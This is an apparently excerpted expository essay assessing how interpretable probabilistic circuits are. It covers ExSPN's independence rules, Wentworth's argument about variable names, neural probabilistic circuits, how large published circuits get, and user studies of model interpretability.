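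Karanam, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models*, propose an algorithm called ExSPN, which describes each hidden context approximately by a rule about observed variables. An exact description of a context over n binary variables may need 2ⁿ numbers, one for each combination of values. ExSPN gives up exactness for a shorter description. It works as follows:

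1. Convert the circuit to a standard form in which every input distribution covers one variable. The new circuit can be as large as the square of the original size.
2. Assign each row of data to one input of every sum node that it reaches. LearnSPN already does this when it clusters the rows. For other circuits, ExSPN sends each row down its most probable route.
3. Draw a tree with a node for each product, showing how that product partitions its scope.
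4. For each branch of the tree, train a classifier to predict from the observed variables which rows belong there. The variables that matter most to the classifier provide the branch's label. In the experiments, the classifier was a decision tree with at most two levels.
5. If the tree is too large, delete the branches that contain few rows.

An example in the paper has three binary variables called Write, Study and Pass, presumably about students and an exam. ExSPN labels the circuit's two branches "not Write" and "Write". The product in the first branch separates all three variables, and the product in the second separates {Write} from {Study, Pass}. A reader can see at once that studying is related to passing only among students who write the exam. The original circuit encodes the same partitions, but its sum node has weights and no labels.

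ExSPN works best when observed variables almost determine the hidden choice, which is rare in real data. Karanam and colleagues tested it on 30,000 points drawn from three widely separated bell-shaped clusters in four dimensions. The first coordinate averages about 2, −8 or 8 depending on the cluster, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a rule using only this coordinate identifies the cluster almost perfectly.

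### From 342 products to 23 rules

Before any pruning, ExSPN produces one rule for each product node, so the number of rules necessarily equals the number of product nodes. Karanam and colleagues nonetheless present the equal counts as evidence that the method recovers every independence in the circuit. They then keep only rules that cover enough rows and have a precision and a recall of at least 0.7. Precision is the share of label-matching rows that belong to the branch, and recall is the share of the branch's rows that match the label.

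These are the results for six of the 11 datasets. The last column shows how many rules a standard method for finding associations produced from the same data:

| Dataset | Variables | Product nodes | Rules kept | Rules kept if rows are assigned after training | Association rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic clusters | 4 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Mushroom | 23 | 39 | 14 | 13 | 10,704 |
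| NLTCS | 16 | 74 | 19 | 19 | 165 |
| Plants | 70 | 342 | 23 | 32 | 1,043 |
| Abalone | 9 | 194 | 4 | 8 | 730 |
| Pregnancy study | 8 | 104 | 31 | 35 | 21 |

On Plants, ExSPN reduces 342 product nodes to 23 rules by discarding the other 319, so the rules describe about 7% of the circuit's products. Karanam and colleagues do not report how well these rules reproduce the circuit's probabilities. The number of rules also depends on how ExSPN assigns rows to branches. For this circuit, it keeps 23 rules when it uses the assignment from training and 32 when it works out the assignment afterwards.

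The rules are longer than the association rules, averaging 6.2 conditions on Plants compared with 1.7. On most datasets there are far fewer rules than association rules, but on the pregnancy data the association rules are both fewer and shorter.

A rule can pass the thresholds and still be badly wrong. Suppose the earlier mixture of X and Y has a third variable, Z. Within each component, all three variables are independent, and each equals 1 with probability 0.9 in the first component and 0.1 in the second. The label "Z = 1" has a precision and a recall of 0.9 for the first component, so ExSPN could keep the rule that X and Y are independent when Z = 1. But among cases with Z = 1, the probability that X = 1 is about 89% if Y = 1 and 50% if Y = 0. X and Y are independent once the hidden component is known, but Z identifies that component imperfectly, so much of their dependence remains.

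### One clinician's judgement

The pregnancy data come from a study of women having their first baby. ExSPN's tree first splits on gestational diabetes, which is diabetes that develops during pregnancy. In the tree, body mass index is independent of all the other variables for women without gestational diabetes, but depends on age, race and education for women who have it.

Karanam and colleagues report that David Haas, a clinician and co-author of the paper, validated these independencies. They don't describe how he judged the rules or whether he rejected any. His approval is some evidence that an expert can read the tree, but weak evidence that the rules are true. Gestational diabetes is an observed variable, so one could check the independence directly in the records of women without it, but the paper doesn't report such a check.

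### Burglary, earthquake and alarm

Karanam and colleagues also used data from three Bayesian networks for which they knew the correct independencies. In the Earthquake network, a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm, and two neighbours, John and Mary, may call if they hear it. ExSPN produced 12 statements from a circuit trained on this data, and ten were correct. The two errors were that burglary and earthquake are independent when the alarm has sounded and when it has not.

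Burglaries and earthquakes are independent as long as nobody knows about the alarm. To see why this changes, suppose each has a probability of 10%, and the alarm sounds with probability 90% if at least one of them happens and never otherwise. These numbers are for illustration and do not come from the paper. They give the following probabilities of a burglary:

| What is known | Probability of a burglary |
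| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10% |
| The alarm sounded | 53% |
| The alarm sounded and there was an earthquake | 10% |
| The alarm did not sound | 1.2% |
| The alarm did not sound and there was an earthquake | 10% |

When the alarm sounds, a burglary becomes a likely explanation. If we then learn there was an earthquake, that explains the alarm, and the probability of a burglary drops back to 10%. When the alarm stays silent, a burglary becomes unlikely. But an earthquake should have set off the alarm with or without a burglary, so if we learn there was one, the silence is no longer evidence against a burglary. In both cases, learning about the earthquake changes the probability of a burglary, so the two are dependent once we know whether the alarm sounded.

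How burglary and earthquake combine to trigger the alarm determines whether they are dependent while it is silent. If each had a separate, independent chance of triggering the alarm, they would stay independent during silence. The dependence after an alarm matters more, because people usually ask about causes once something has happened.

A method that assumed everything was independent given the alarm would also get ten of the 12 statements right, without looking at the data. Leaving out the alarm, the network has four variables, which form six pairs. Two alarm states make 12 statements, and ExSPN's list calls the pair independent in every one. The same thing happened with the Cancer network, in which pollution and smoking can both cause cancer. Ten of 12 statements were correct, and both errors concerned the two causes.

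On Asia, a network about lung disease, 22 of 25 statements were correct. One error treated lung cancer and tuberculosis as independent among patients who had visited Asia and had at least one of the two diseases. In this group, a patient without lung cancer must have tuberculosis. Another error treated smoking and bronchitis as independent, although smoking is a direct cause of bronchitis in this network. Some labels were also hard to read. One context was that the patient either had at least one of the two diseases and had not visited Asia, or had neither disease. A simpler description is everyone except visitors to Asia who had at least one of the diseases.

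These errors matter for understanding because they concern competing causes, which doctors and investigators often want to reason about. But ExSPN made the errors easy to find. Anyone who knows how alarms work can read the 12 statements and object to two of them. The same errors would be much harder to notice in a graph of sums, products and weights.

### How much the names explain

The reader can object because the variables are called "Burglary", "Earthquake" and "Alarm". If they were called V1, V2 and V3, the statement that V1 and V2 are independent given V3 would seem as plausible as any other.

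John Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) bases a general criticism on this. His example is a small causal model in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The mathematics does not depend on the variables' names, so the same code could describe how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep. Replacing the names with random strings leaves the calculations unchanged but makes the model look much harder to interpret.

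In Wentworth's view, interpretability is the connection between a model's internal quantities and things in the world. To interpret a neural network, one might look for a neuron that reliably responds to trees. The equivalent task for a probabilistic model is to work out what each node stands for without seeing its name. He thinks people are no better at this than at interpreting neural networks. He also argues that names can mislead, because a node called "tree" may not reliably represent trees, whereas people can at least tell that they don't know what an unlabelled neuron represents.

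This argument applies to some parts of a probabilistic circuit more than others. The observed variables get their names from the data. If a column is called "age", a reader can find out who recorded it and how, and the input distributions describe that column. A neuron in the middle of a network has no such connection to a column in the data. But the circuit's hidden choices have no names, and neither do the contexts that depend on them. A reader can therefore use the disjoint-scope rule to learn which named variables a node covers, but not what the cases it describes have in common.

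Names also matter more for some kinds of understanding than others. A person can calculate a circuit's output or predict the effect of changing a weight without knowing what the variables mean, but needs that knowledge to say what a part does or notice an error. Lipton rules out anonymous features for a similar reason. Of these four abilities, Wentworth's definition of interpretability covers only the two that require knowing what the variables mean.

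A commenter on Wentworth's page accepts his main point but objects to the title. If a probabilistic model solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters and a neural network needs 5,000, it is reasonable to call the probabilistic model more interpretable, even without names for its parameters. But if the models need a trillion and a quadrillion parameters respectively, neither is interpretable in practice. The commenter suggests that a title claiming probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too" would have been more defensible. The commenter also distinguishes current probabilistic programs, which typically have a handful of understandable parameters, from the much larger ones that general intelligence would need.

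This is a good objection, but it helps probabilistic circuits only if they are much smaller than neural networks for the same task. The digit circuit of Vergari and colleagues has about as many connections as the 198,500 in an ordinary network with 784 inputs, 250 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. The two do different jobs, since the circuit models every pixel and the network would only predict a label, but the circuit's size gives no advantage to someone trying to read it.

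### When people supply the names

One way to get meaningful parts is to choose them in advance. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, do this for image classification. (Despite the similar name, their model is unrelated to the probabilistic neural circuits of Zuidberg Dos Martires.) A neural network first estimates attributes that people have named, such as the colour, shape, symbol and text of a traffic sign. A probabilistic circuit over the attributes and the class then predicts the class. For an image x, a class y and attributes a₁ to a_K, the formula is

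P(y | x) = Σ P(y | a₁, …, a_K) × P(a₁ | x) × … × P(a_K | x),

where the sum runs over every combination of attribute values. Suppose the neural network gives "red" a probability of 0.9, "circle" 0.8 and "slash" 0.95, and every red circle with a slash is a no-entry sign. This combination then contributes 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684 to the probability of "no entry". The explanation for a prediction is the combination that contributes most.

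Chen and colleagues learn one version of the circuit from data with LearnSPN. For the other, people write the rules, and each rule becomes a product node that multiplies indicators for the attributes and the class. A single sum node combines the products, weighting each by its rule's frequency in the data. This circuit has no hidden choice, because every branch corresponds to a combination of named attributes.

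They compared both versions with an ordinary neural network and with a concept bottleneck model, which also recognises named concepts but predicts the class with a linear layer. These are the shares of test images that each classified correctly:

| Model | Sum of two digits | Traffic signs | Celebrity faces | Animals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary neural network | 99.1% | 99.9% | 37.0% | 93.4% |
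| Concept bottleneck model | 98.6% | 99.8% | 16.6% | 82.3% |
| Circuit learned from data | 99.2% | 99.9% | 33.7% | 87.3% |
| Circuit written by people | 99.2% | 99.9% | 31.7% | 68.5% |

For digits and traffic signs, named attributes determine the class almost completely, and the readable model loses no accuracy. For animals, the hand-written circuit makes nearly five times as many errors as the ordinary network. Chen and colleagues assume that the attributes contain everything in the image relevant to the class. If two species have the same values for colour, surface, body and limbs, no circuit over those attributes can distinguish them.

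They also prove that the errors of the parts limit the error of the whole model. They measure each error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Averaged over images, the error of the whole model is at most the sum of the errors for the individual attributes plus twice the error of the circuit. With four attributes at 0.01 each and a circuit at 0.02, the total error is at most 0.08. The result requires the attributes to be sufficient, as above, and independent of each other given the image. It concerns accuracy, and a person could know that every part is accurate without knowing how any of them works.

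Wentworth's warning about misleading names still applies, because after training the two parts separately, Chen and colleagues train them together to predict the class. This stage's loss rewards only correct classes, so an output called "red" could stop tracking redness if that improved the predictions. They propose the alignment rate, which measures how often the explanation for a correct prediction matches the attributes recorded for the image. This tests whether the names are accurate, but not whether they help a person understand.

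Decomposability does little to make this model readable. Each hand-written product is easy to understand because it is a short rule about familiar attributes. Chen and colleagues also count the concept bottleneck model as interpretable, though its linear layer doesn't follow the disjoint-scope rule.

### From readable parts to a readable whole

Even if a person could read every part, they would have to combine a large number of them. The circuits in published work differ enormously in size:

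| Circuit | Variables | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Darwiche's table | 2 | 2 product nodes |
| Karanam and colleagues, synthetic clusters | 4 | 7 product nodes |
| Karanam and colleagues, Plants | 70 | 342 product nodes |
| Vergari and colleagues, digits | 784 | 20,948 product nodes |
| Shao and Liu, photographs | 768 | Up to 2,048 components at each position |

Spending one minute on each node of the digit circuit would take more than 400 eight-hour days. A single position in the circuits that Shao and Liu trained in 2026 can be larger than the digit circuit, with about 4.2 million weights if each of 2,048 sums averages 2,048 products. The examples that make probabilistic circuits look transparent are at the top of the table, and the models that compete on images are at the bottom.

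Another obstacle, besides size, is that some properties depend on several parts together, such as how often X and Y agree in the earlier mixture. With two components, combining the parts is a short calculation. With thousands of components and several layers, knowing the rules for combining them helps a person about as much as knowing that a neural network multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero, which no one regards as an explanation of what the network has learned.

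A probabilistic circuit offers a way around this problem because a person can query it without reading it. Someone who doubts the rules for the Earthquake data could compute the circuit's probability of a burglary given the alarm, and its probability given both the alarm and an earthquake. If the two probabilities are equal, the error is in the circuit itself, and if they differ, ExSPN's approximation introduced it. Each probability is exact for the model, no matter how many hidden contexts there are.

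This is probably the clearest way in which decomposability helps people understand a model. But any valid partition provides this benefit. For instance, the three equivalent circuits for four-bit strings give identical answers to every question. A person can learn a great deal about the distribution from these answers without learning anything about what the individual nodes mean.

### Experiments with people

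*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people understand a model better when they can see how it works. In a series of preregistered experiments, about 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, such as floor area and the number of bathrooms, and only some participants could see how it weighted them. The model made the same predictions in every condition, so any differences came from what people saw.

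People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely when that would have helped. When the model made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, people who could see its workings were less likely to notice and correct it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded them.

This supports the earlier distinction between predicting a model's output and noticing that it is wrong. Making the model visible helped people predict its output but made them worse at noticing its errors, even though a linear model with named features is about as simple as models get. We therefore can't infer that people will catch a graph's errors just because the graph is readable.

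The experiments tested linear models, so the result may not carry over to probabilistic circuits. ExSPN presents statements about independence, which people might find easier to check than a list of weights, as the burglary example suggests. But people might accept a plausible statement too readily. Karanam and colleagues ran no user study that could distinguish these possibilities. The survey in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* doesn't settle the question either, because its participants worked with mathematical formulas.

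A test on circuits would also have to separate the effect of the partition from the effects of size and variable names. If people did better with ExSPN's 23 rules for the Plants dataset than with a neural network, the reason might be that there were so few rules, or that the rules mentioned familiar places. Comparing two circuits for the same distribution, with the same variable names and number of nodes but different partitions, would better isolate the partition's effect.
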